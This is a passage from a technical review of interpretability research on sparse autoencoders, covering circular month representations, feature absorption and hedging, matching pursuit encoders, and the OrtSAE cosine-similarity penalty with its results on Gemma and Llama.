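Language models also represent months and weekdays in circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these circles to how often the words occur near each other in text. For two months, this depends mainly on the time between them, so a table of these frequencies, adjusted for how common each month is, looks the same from any starting month. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings, vectors learned from how often words occur together, encode the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which here complete one cycle per year. Using the sine and cosine as coordinates places the months on a circle. The predicted geometry matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models.

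The circle also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", still carried information about the season. Two features can therefore have similar directions even if they never co-activate, because both co-activate with the same third features. The co-activation constraint would permit this overlap, even though the overlap reflects what the features mean.

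A circle can reflect the data without the model using it to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around its circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The model combined the two numbers around layer 18, but a circle for the answer did not appear at the same position in the text until layers 22 to 25.

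### Incidental and structural overlap

*Spectral Superposition* distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, unrelated features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" share dimensions because they seldom occur together. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are. An interpretability method should undo incidental interference but preserve structural interference, which a list of separate feature directions omits.

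The paper illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to it. To find such groups, the method computes the frame operator F = WWᵀ, a matrix that does not depend on the order of the features. Its eigenspaces are the subspaces in which F stretches every vector by the same factor. Here the factor is 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the axis, so the two groups lie in different eigenspaces. For features in a trained network, one can calculate what share of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace. Features with no eigenspace in common are orthogonal and cannot interfere.

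The proof that features separate into orthogonal subspaces assumes that the features fully use the available dimensions. This condition nearly held in 3,200 training runs of toy models with 1,024 features each.

The method identifies which features share a subspace, but not why they share it. In toy models, three independent features can form the same triangle as "rock", "paper" and "scissors". Every pair has the same cosine, so the geometry also does not show which choice beats which. Distinguishing incidental overlap from structural overlap requires information from outside the weights, such as which features occur together or how the network uses them.

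The method also works poorly for the low-rank solution described earlier, where F is the identity matrix and has only one eigenspace. If months formed a circle in two dimensions and weekdays formed another in two different dimensions, F would stretch all four dimensions equally. The method would put all nineteen features in one group, although months and weekdays do not overlap.

### Features that encode a continuous value

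Some geometric structure appears even when inputs are uncorrelated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* attributes it to value-coding features, which represent a quantity, such as latitude, along a direction. Presence-coding features, by contrast, represent whether a property is present, such as the word "cat" appearing in a text.

In one experiment, a small network received two of the 1,000 largest US cities and had to predict which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and linear decoders trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the part of each city's vector that encoded coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part reduced it to 22%.

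Whether this map violates the orthogonality constraint depends on what counts as a feature. If each city is a feature, it does, because nearby cities have overlapping directions. If latitude and longitude are the features, the map needs only two directions, which can be orthogonal. Nearby cities then have similar vectors because their latitudes and longitudes are similar, so the overlap is not interference.

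The weekday circle could be of this type, with the points between Monday and Tuesday representing times in between. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence for this in three language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, mentioning a clock time moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same size in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the representation towards the centre of the circle instead of along its edge.

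Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. This fits the explanation based on correlated presence features better than one based on a continuous value. It does not rule out value coding for continuous quantities such as colour, which they did not test.

### When the usual correlation fails

Evidence from context is misleading when features occur in an unusual combination. Suppose, in the ideal circle of months, that July has a value of 1 and the other eleven months are at 0, a combination that never appeared in the training data. The reading for July is only 0.17, and the readings for June and August are both 0.14. These readings preserve the time of year but barely show which month the text mentioned. A threshold helps little because the false readings are almost as large as the true one.

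The bag-of-words autoencoder had a milder form of this problem. It reconstructed "Christmas" as 0.2 instead of 1 when no other word was present. The negative bias that keeps it from reconstructing "Christmas" in December texts that lack the word also weakens the output when the word appears in an unusual context. An attacker could exploit this dependence on context. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* shows that correlations in the data shape the overlaps between features, which makes some of a network's weaknesses predictable.

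This matters for interpretability even when the autoencoder's average squared error is low. A high reading for "Beatles" may mean that the text contains the word, or only that it contains several words that usually accompany it. Because the reading is partly a prediction from context, it doesn't reliably show whether a specific feature was present.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. The autoencoder has to reproduce its input, so it benefits directly from guessing a word from its neighbours. A language model has to predict the next token, and later layers may need to distinguish features that usually occur together. The researchers found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared, which is also a reconstruction task. They also used tied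 weights in their autoencoders and did not establish when helpful interference outweighs filtering.

The token embeddings of language models provide some evidence that overlap carries useful information. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, derived directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard, from pairs of antonyms. In Gemma 3 models, the positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. After whitening, a transformation that removes correlations between the dimensions of the space, average agreement with the human ratings fell by about 20%.

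The overlap also caused interference. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word along one scale, the model's ratings of it on other scales changed too, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful," for instance, also made the model rate it as more kind. These embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, so the experiment does not test whether features in later layers benefit from overlap in the same way.

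## General and specific features that are active together

Some features co-activate because one implies the other. The word "elephant" starts with E, so a model that represents both the word and its first letter must activate both features on it. The co-activation constraint allows this if the two directions barely overlap. A ban on all co-activation would rule out this correct description. SAEs often learn an incorrect description that would satisfy such a ban.

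### Absorption in two dimensions

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with E" and f₂ the direction for everything else that distinguishes "elephant". Both have length one and are orthogonal to each other. If we ignore all other features, the activation vector is f₁ on "eagle" and f₁ + f₂ on "elephant".

An SAE can represent these vectors with one latent for f₁ and one for f₂. It can also replace the direction of the specific latent with (f₁ + f₂)/√2, which already contains the general feature. In this second case, called absorption, the general latent does not activate on "elephant".

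| | Correct solution | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Activations on "eagle" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "elephant" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations on "elephant" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity of the latents | 0 | 0.71 |
| Co-activation | On every "elephant" | Never |
| Effective interference | 0 | 0 |

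Effective interference is zero in both the correct solution, where the cosine is zero, and the absorbed one, where the latents never fire together. In Costa and Tolooshams's terms, the absorbed pair is an unrealized overlap, just like a pair of features that really do exclude each other. Both solutions satisfy the co-activation constraint, but only the correct one satisfies a strict orthogonality constraint.

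This is harmful because the general latent now detects words that start with E, except "elephant". Its strongest examples would still all start with E, so someone inspecting them would probably miss the exception.

The general latent's decoder direction is still f₁, but its encoder direction is f₁ − f₂, so it reads 1 on "eagle" and 0 on "elephant". A tied encoder would read 1 on both words, so no threshold could turn the latent off for only one of them. Absorption therefore requires separate encoder directions or competition between latents, as in a TopK SAE.

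### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption lowers the training loss. They use a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption and consider an SAE with these weights:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

1. If only the general feature is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is f₁.
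2. If both features are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂.
3. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ.
4. Let p be the probability that only the general feature is present, and q the probability that both are. The expected sum of activations is p + q(2 − δ).

Increasing δ lowers the sparsity penalty at rate q and leaves the reconstruction error at zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss until absorption is complete, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs.

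At δ = 1 the sparsity penalty on a joint input is 1 instead of the 1.41 in the earlier example, because the proof does not scale the decoder directions to length one. With that scaling, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls continuously, from 2 to 1.41, so the result does not depend on letting decoder directions grow. A penalty on the number of active latents instead stays at 2 until absorption is complete and then drops to 1.

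Effective interference along this path is qδ(1 − δ). It peaks at δ = 0.5 and can reveal partial absorption, but it returns to zero when absorption is complete.

The proof compares only SAEs of this form, on features with a fixed strength of 1, so it does not show that absorption is the best of all solutions. But Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in trained SAEs. They generated data from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and trained SAEs with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but learned the absorbed solution when one feature could occur only together with another. Superposition was not the cause, because 50 dimensions left ample room for every feature.

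If the strength of the general feature varies, the specific latent can't always represent it at the right strength, and absorption becomes partial. With both features at strength 1, the specific latent fired at 1.27 and the general latent at 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent did not fire. The pattern was weaker but still appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

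### Absorption in language-model SAEs

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature whose correct value they knew for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. They compared each probe with the best-matching latent in each of the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and no SAE matched the probes.

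In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, the latent for "starts with S" seemed reliable, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. But on the word "short" it did not fire, and a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. That latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the general latent normally did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. Removing only the part orthogonal to the probe direction had no significant effect, so the model was using the letter information in the "short" latent.

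They then counted such cases automatically. A case counts as absorption if:

- the probe identifies the letter but none of the letter's latents fire;
- the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe;
- that effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including the hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general feature. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that the model has copied the letter to another position in the text.

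A near-orthogonality constraint with a tolerance of 0.15 would allow the "short" latent to keep its share of "starts with S", because the cosine between them is only 0.12. If an absorbing latent contains the general feature at strength a and its own content at strength b, its cosine with the general direction is a/√(a² + b²). This is 0.71 when a and b are equal, and 0.12 when b is about eight times a. For comparison, among 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a given direction's closest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.08.

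### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs when both features have a latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own, it mixes correlated features into one latent, even if their directions in the model are orthogonal.

The reason is the reconstruction loss. Suppose that an SAE has a single latent, which fires at 1 whenever feature 1 is present, and that feature 2 has no latent. The best constant vector for the decoder to add is the average input when the latent is off. The best direction for the latent is the change in that average when it turns on:

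f₁ + [P(2 | 1 present) − P(2 | 1 absent)] f₂,

where P(2 | 1 present) is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present. Whenever the two probabilities differ, the latent should include some of feature 2. The experiments with one latent and two orthogonal features agree with the sign of this formula in every case except under a strong sparsity penalty.

| Relation | P(2 \| 1 present) | P(2 \| 1 absent) | Predicted amount of f₂ | Result of training |
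|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 implies feature 1 | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of the amount of f₁ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | Positive, or none with a strong sparsity penalty |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Negative |

For the implied feature, which is present on 5% of inputs, including 0.2f₂ lowers the expected squared error from 0.05 to 0.04. The amount in the last row is negative because the constant vector already contains some of feature 2, which the latent has to subtract. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this, because a negative component never makes the latent fire more often.

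With a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated and anti-correlated features correctly. For an implied feature, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

To detect hedging in language-model SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from that feature. They found such movement at every width they tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and by far the most at widths of 4,096 or fewer. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to detect links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction detected the HTML attribute "rel", which such links use.

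Absorption gets worse in wide SAEs and hedging gets worse in narrow ones, so changing an SAE's width trades one problem for the other. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off within a single dictionary. Their small inner groups of latents must reconstruct the input alone, which discourages absorption but makes each group hedge like a narrow SAE. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner group a weight of 0.25 in the loss produced almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each group at about 0.75 times the next larger one improved several benchmark scores. *Feature Hedging* also shows that no single weight can balance the two effects for every feature.

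Neither constraint addresses hedging directly. Both compare pairs of latents, but here one of the features has no latent.

### Conditional orthogonality

In the "elephant" example, f₂ stood for what the word adds to "starts with E", and language models seem to represent many categories similarly. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier findings that a model represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what makes a dog a corgi. The "corgi" vector therefore overlaps with the "dog" vector, but the added part tends to be orthogonal to the "dog" vector. The added parts for different breeds can overlap with each other.

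*From Flat to Hierarchical* turns this geometry into a constraint called conditional orthogonality. Each feature has a level in a hierarchy, such as 1 for "dog" and 2 for "corgi, given dog". The constraint requires

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever features i and j are at different levels,

and sets no limit on overlap within a level. Different levels therefore occupy orthogonal subspaces, whose dimensions cannot add up to more than the space has. Within its subspace, a level can hold any number of features if their directions overlap.

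This suits a hierarchy in which general and specific features are active together but features on the same level exclude each other, as a dog is usually not both a corgi and a greyhound. But the definition does not mention activations. It would allow "the text is in French" and "the text is a contract" to share a direction if both were at level 1, although many texts have both properties. It would also forbid overlap between "vehicle" and "corgi, given dog", which rarely occur together. The co-activation constraint would forbid overlap in the first pair and allow it in the second.

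### Matching pursuit step by step

An encoder for such features has to separate overlapping directions within a level. The repeated selection and subtraction in *From Flat to Hierarchical* is a classical algorithm called matching pursuit. Suppose that the decoder directions are

- "dog": (1, 0, 0)
- "corgi, given dog": (0, 1, 0)
- "greyhound, given dog": (0, 0.6, 0.8)

and that the input has "dog" at 3 and "corgi" at 2, which gives the vector (3, 2, 0).

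1. The residual, the part that the encoder has not yet explained, starts as the whole vector (minus a constant bias, here zero).
2. The encoder takes the inner product of the residual with every direction: 3 for "dog", 2 for "corgi" and 1.2 for "greyhound".
3. It selects the largest, sets the "dog" latent to 3 and subtracts that latent's contribution. The residual is now (0, 2, 0).
4. It repeats the comparison. The readings are 0, 2 and 1.2, so it sets "corgi" to 2, which leaves a residual of zero.
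5. It stops after a fixed number of steps or when the residual is small enough.

"Greyhound" correctly stays at zero. An ordinary encoder reading along the same directions would need a threshold above 1.2 to reject it.

Each step leaves a residual that is orthogonal to the direction just selected, and it reduces the residual's squared length by the square of the activation it assigned. Additional steps therefore never make the reconstruction worse. But the residual may not stay orthogonal to directions selected earlier. The encoder also still depends on the co-activation constraint, under which strongly overlapping features are not active together.

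Absorption can still occur with matching pursuit. If the dictionary contained the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 from the "elephant" example, the encoder would select it first on "elephant" and finish in one step. Whether training produces that direction depends on whether it rewards using fewer steps.

### Results without superposition

The main synthetic test in *From Flat to Hierarchical* used a hierarchy of 20 features. Eleven were general, and three of those had three specific features each. Every input contained one general feature and at most one specific feature, with an average of 1.36 active features per input. The researchers varied the cosine similarity between specific features under the same general feature.

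| Cosine within a group | ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs | Matryoshka SAE | Matching pursuit SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absorption | Sometimes avoided absorption, but added negative overlaps | Exact recovery |
| 0.3 | Absorption, with some of the true overlap | Inconsistent, with little of the true overlap | Exact recovery |
| 0.6 | Some of the true overlap | Missed the true overlap | Partial recovery |
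| 0.9 | Poor recovery | Poor recovery | Kept the levels apart but used only one specific feature per parent |

Two aspects of the test favoured matching pursuit. The features were in a 20-dimensional space, so there was no superposition. The other SAEs also had to match an average of 1.36 active latents, while matching pursuit could keep selecting latents until the residual was below 0.05 or its selection stopped changing. This reduced the benefit it could get from absorption.

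On activations from four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those active on the same input overlapped less. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also found it on handwritten digits, where the first steps of matching pursuit tended to select shapes resembling whole digits and later steps added individual pen strokes.

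The co-activation constraint permits this arrangement, but the algorithm partly produces it by design. Once the encoder has subtracted a latent's contribution, any closely aligned latent has a low reading and is unlikely to be selected next. Low overlap among active latents is therefore weak evidence that the model's own features are arranged this way.

Matching pursuit also found more latents that responded to both images and captions in CLIP and similar models. Standard SAEs mostly learned separate latents for the two kinds of input.

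### Results with superposition

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested matching pursuit on synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at once. About two thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies in which the specific features under a parent could be active only when the parent was, and only one at a time. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

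Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best despite their poor reconstruction. Their latents detected the best-matching features with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes.

The researchers then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more, and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more but recovered the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features. At each step, it can select any direction that fits the remaining vector, even one that doesn't correspond to a feature.

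The same contrast between reconstruction and feature quality appears in SAEs trained on language models. In Vompa's result on Qwen3-4B, repeated selection preserved the model's predictions better than a one-step encoder did. This is therefore not evidence that repeated selection found more accurate features. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should test feature recovery separately, even when reconstruction is accurate.

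### Choosing a constraint for each relation

Muchane and colleagues build the relation between general and specific features into the SAE. Each general latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 specific latents. The small SAE runs only when the general latent is active, and it can activate only one specific latent at a time. A specific latent therefore can't turn off its own general latent, although a different general latent could still absorb part of it. On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE. One general latent responded to marriage and had specific latents for divorce and engagement.

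The design allows co-activation between levels and forbids it within a group. Other relations call for different constraints.

| Relation | Co-activation | Suitable constraint |
|---|---|---|
| One feature implies the other ("elephant" and "starts with E") | Whenever the specific feature is active | Orthogonal directions, with co-activation allowed |
| Alternatives ("corgi" and "greyhound") | Rare or never | Overlap allowed, if the encoder makes the latents compete |
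| Unrelated ("the text is in French" and "the text is a contract") | Occasional | Near-orthogonal directions |
| Correlated ("December" and "Christmas") | Frequent | Near-orthogonal directions to detect each word separately; some overlap if only average reconstruction matters |

Latent activations alone do not show whether two features are alternatives or a general feature and a specific one, because absorption makes both cases look like alternatives. Absorption can also make the directions of true alternatives overlap. If "corgi" and "greyhound" both absorb "dog", and all three underlying directions are orthogonal and equally strong, the two breed latents have a cosine of 0.5 and never fire together. This pair would satisfy the co-activation constraint even though the "dog" latent does not fire on either breed. An independent test for "dog", such as a probe trained on labelled examples,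 is needed to detect the error.

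## Autoencoders trained with a penalty on cosine similarity

When the "elephant" latent absorbs "starts with E", the decoder directions of the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, whereas in the correct solution they are orthogonal. A training penalty on cosine similarity should therefore favour the correct solution.

The cosine similarity penalty should also discourage composition, in which an SAE merges independent features into one latent. For example, a single latent for "red square" lets the SAE represent a red square with one active latent instead of two, which training for sparsity favors. If "red" and "square" have orthogonal directions and equal strength, the merged latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them.

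### The early proposal

Till proposed a penalty on cosine similarity in a 2024 forum post. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) summarizes the argument that an SAE ignoring near-orthogonality may miss the true features, because there are infinitely many ways to decompose an activation vector.

Till's example has three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE may learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the combination, leaving none for feature 3. This lowers the loss if the sparsity gained on the frequent combination outweighs the reconstruction error on the rare feature. Till suggested adding the absolute cosines between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss. With this penalty, reconstruction should become substantially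 worse if the model's features are not nearly orthogonal.

A commenter ran a small trial on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. The reconstruction score was 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 without the cosine similarity penalty, and 0.828 at an L0 of about 18 with it. The drop was modest, but the trial did not test whether the latents had become more interpretable.

Another commenter objected that an SAE could learn combinations without using overlapping directions. Let feature A be (0, 1) and feature B be (1, 0). Encoder directions of (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a suitable bias, detect "A without B", "both" and "B without A". The direction (1, 1) is orthogonal to the other two, which are opposites. But to reconstruct the inputs, the decoder needs the directions (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others. The objection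 therefore applies only to a penalty on the encoder, and Till had proposed one on the decoder.

Comparing every pair of latents at each training step takes a lot of compute, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. Also, if some true features overlap, a strong penalty will distort them.

### How OrtSAE works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, made the idea practical for large dictionaries. They started from a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and added a penalty, which they compute as follows:

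1. Divide the latents at random into eight chunks of 8,192.
2. Within each chunk, calculate the cosine between every two decoder directions.
3. For each latent, keep only the largest of its cosines.
4. Square these values and average them over all latents.
5. Multiply the average by 0.25 and add it to the training loss.

A latent whose cosine similarity with its closest neighbour in the chunk is 0.7 contributes 0.49 to the average, while one with a similarity of 0.1 contributes only 0.01.

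Splitting the latents into chunks reduces the number of comparisons to an eighth. Because the chunk size is fixed, computation grows in proportion to the number of latents instead of its square. Any two latents share a chunk on about one step in eight. Training on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048 takes about 244,000 steps, so each pair shares a chunk roughly 30,000 times.

Applying the penalty on every fifth step at five times the weight gave similar results, and training took 11% longer than for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

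Dividing the latents into more, smaller chunks weakens the penalty, because each latent is compared with its nearest neighbour less often. The average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was about 0.10 with 4 chunks and about 0.20 with 64, and absorption and composition were also slightly higher with 64. This is evidence that the penalty itself causes the improvements.

The penalty takes the maximum over signed cosines, so a latent pointing in the opposite direction, with a cosine of −1, incurs no penalty. This is reasonable for an SAE whose activations cannot be negative, because a threshold of zero removes false readings from negative overlaps. Miller and colleagues' penalty squares the inner product of every pair, so it penalizes opposite directions as much as identical ones.

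Neither penalty depends on activations, so OrtSAE pushes "corgi" away from "greyhound" as strongly as it pushes "elephant" away from "starts with E". The co-activation constraint, however, would allow the two breeds to overlap.

### Results on Gemma and Llama

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, mainly using activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They repeated the comparison at layer 20 of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives their results for layer 20 of Gemma at an L0 of 70.

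| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (higher is better) | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Average nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Spurious-correlation removal (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |

Compared with BatchTopK, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 57% and composition by 31%, and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. On Llama, absorption fell from 0.148 to 0.070 and composition from 0.461 to 0.316. The abstract of *OrtSAE* (ICLR 2026) gives reductions of 65% and 15%, but those figures are for layer 12 of Gemma.

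On Gemma, the nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.112, close to the 0.09 expected for random directions in 2,304 dimensions. On Llama it was 0.107, compared with about 0.07 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The penalty therefore removed most but not all of the excess overlap between close neighbours.

SAEs trained with the penalty lose little explained variance, so they pass the test that Till proposed, but the test is weak. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs lost only about 6% of their explained variance. An SAE has so many latents that it can reconstruct activations fairly well even when training can barely change their directions. Good reconstruction under an orthogonality penalty is therefore only slight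 evidence that the model's own features are nearly orthogonal.

The last row of the table measures whether an SAE can isolate an unwanted association. A classifier learns to recognize professions from biased data in which, for example, every nurse is a woman. The researchers then switch off the latents most closely associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

OrtSAE's gain of 0.014 on this test is too small to be meaningful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on the same SAE and calculated that, when ten latents are switched off, two single scores must differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. The gain on Llama, from 0.103 to 0.151, is larger than that, but Chanin advises against using the test at all. On synthetic data, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.

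### Automated interpretability scores

The most direct evidence on whether the latents are easier to understand comes from automated interpretability scores. For each SAE, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents, leaving out those that never fire:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, up to ten text sequences on which the latent fires most strongly, and asked for a short description.
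2. They collected 100 other sequences, 50 on which the latent fires at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it does not.
3. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini used only the description to predict which of these sequences activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5. OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored about the same at every sparsity level.

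Equal scores don't rule out a real improvement, because the score measures how well a short description fits a latent, which is a poor way to detect either failure that OrtSAE was meant to fix. One failure is a latent that misses some of its cases, such as a "starts with E" latent that misses "elephant". A description that omits this exception will still be right on almost every test sequence, since few of the random ones contain the word. The other failure is a latent that combines two features, such as "red square", which is also easy to describe.

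Equal scores are also weak evidence that OrtSAE's latents are as meaningful as those of other SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with directions or activation patterns held at or near random values scored 0.87, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The random versions also scored close to the trained ones on two other common tests: 0.69 against 0.72 on finding latents that identify a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one attribute of a model's answer without changing others.

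SAE decoder directions that are drawn uniformly at random and then frozen are closer to orthogonal than OrtSAE's, even though they carry no information about which directions the model uses. Low cosine similarity between latents is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features.

### How much of the composition score follows from the penalty

The composition score uses a meta-SAE, a second SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of the first. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced meta-SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found that latents of a large SAE often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

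Korznikov and colleagues used a meta-SAE with 16,384 latents, a quarter as many as the original SAE, and an average of four active for each decoder direction. The composition score is the share of variance in the decoder directions that the meta-SAE explains. If the directions for "red square", "red circle" and "red car" all contain a "red" component, one meta-latent can explain part of all three. A high score suggests that many latents are built from shared components.

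However, shared components also produce high cosines, which OrtSAE directly penalizes. Suppose that n decoder directions of length one each have an inner product a with the same meta-latent direction:

1. The sum of the n directions has an inner product of na with the meta-latent, so its squared length is at least n²a².
2. That squared length also equals n + n(n − 1)c, where c is the average cosine between the n directions.
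3. Therefore c is at least (na² − 1)/(n − 1).

If a meta-latent accounts for half the squared length of each of 100 directions, their average pairwise cosine is at least 0.49. So a dictionary whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.49 cannot contain such a group, whatever its latents mean.

In an idealized case, orthogonality alone could lower the score to about 0.25. If the space were large enough for all 65,536 decoder directions to be exactly orthogonal, the meta-SAE's 16,384 directions would span at most 16,384 dimensions, so they could account for at most a quarter of the total squared length. The actual space has 2,304 dimensions, so 0.25 is not a strict limit, but OrtSAE's 0.340 is much closer to it than BatchTopK's 0.490 is.

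The composition score still depends on more than the nearest-neighbour cosine. On Llama, an older ReLU SAE had a higher nearest-neighbour cosine than BatchTopK (0.517 compared with 0.327) but a lower composition score (0.413 compared with 0.461). Even so, the penalty would be expected to produce much of OrtSAE's improvement on this score, whether or not the latents became more meaningful. The same applies to the finding that OrtSAE's latents form fewer clusters, because the researchers define clusters by cosine similarity.

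Some individual cases provide better evidence. The researchers looked for BatchTopK directions that a combination of a few OrtSAE directions could reproduce with a cosine similarity above 0.95. One BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" splits into an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" and another for titles and royalty in general. A latent for "jaw" splits into latents for the word "jaw", the mouth and the letters "aw". The components have recognizable meanings, which near-orthogonality alone does not guarantee. But these examples were selected, so they do not show how common such decompositions are.

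Absorption is a measure more independent of the cosine similarity penalty, because the first-letter test for it depends on which latents fire. A dictionary does not pass that test just by being nearly orthogonal.

### The "9% more distinct features"

The abstract of *OrtSAE* also reports that the method "discovers 9% more distinct features". Korznikov and colleagues compared an OrtSAE with a BatchTopK SAE, both at an L0 of 70, and counted a latent as unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other SAE was below 0.2. The 9% is the share of OrtSAE's latents that were unique (about 5,900), compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's (about 1,000). It is not an increase over the number of features BatchTopK found.

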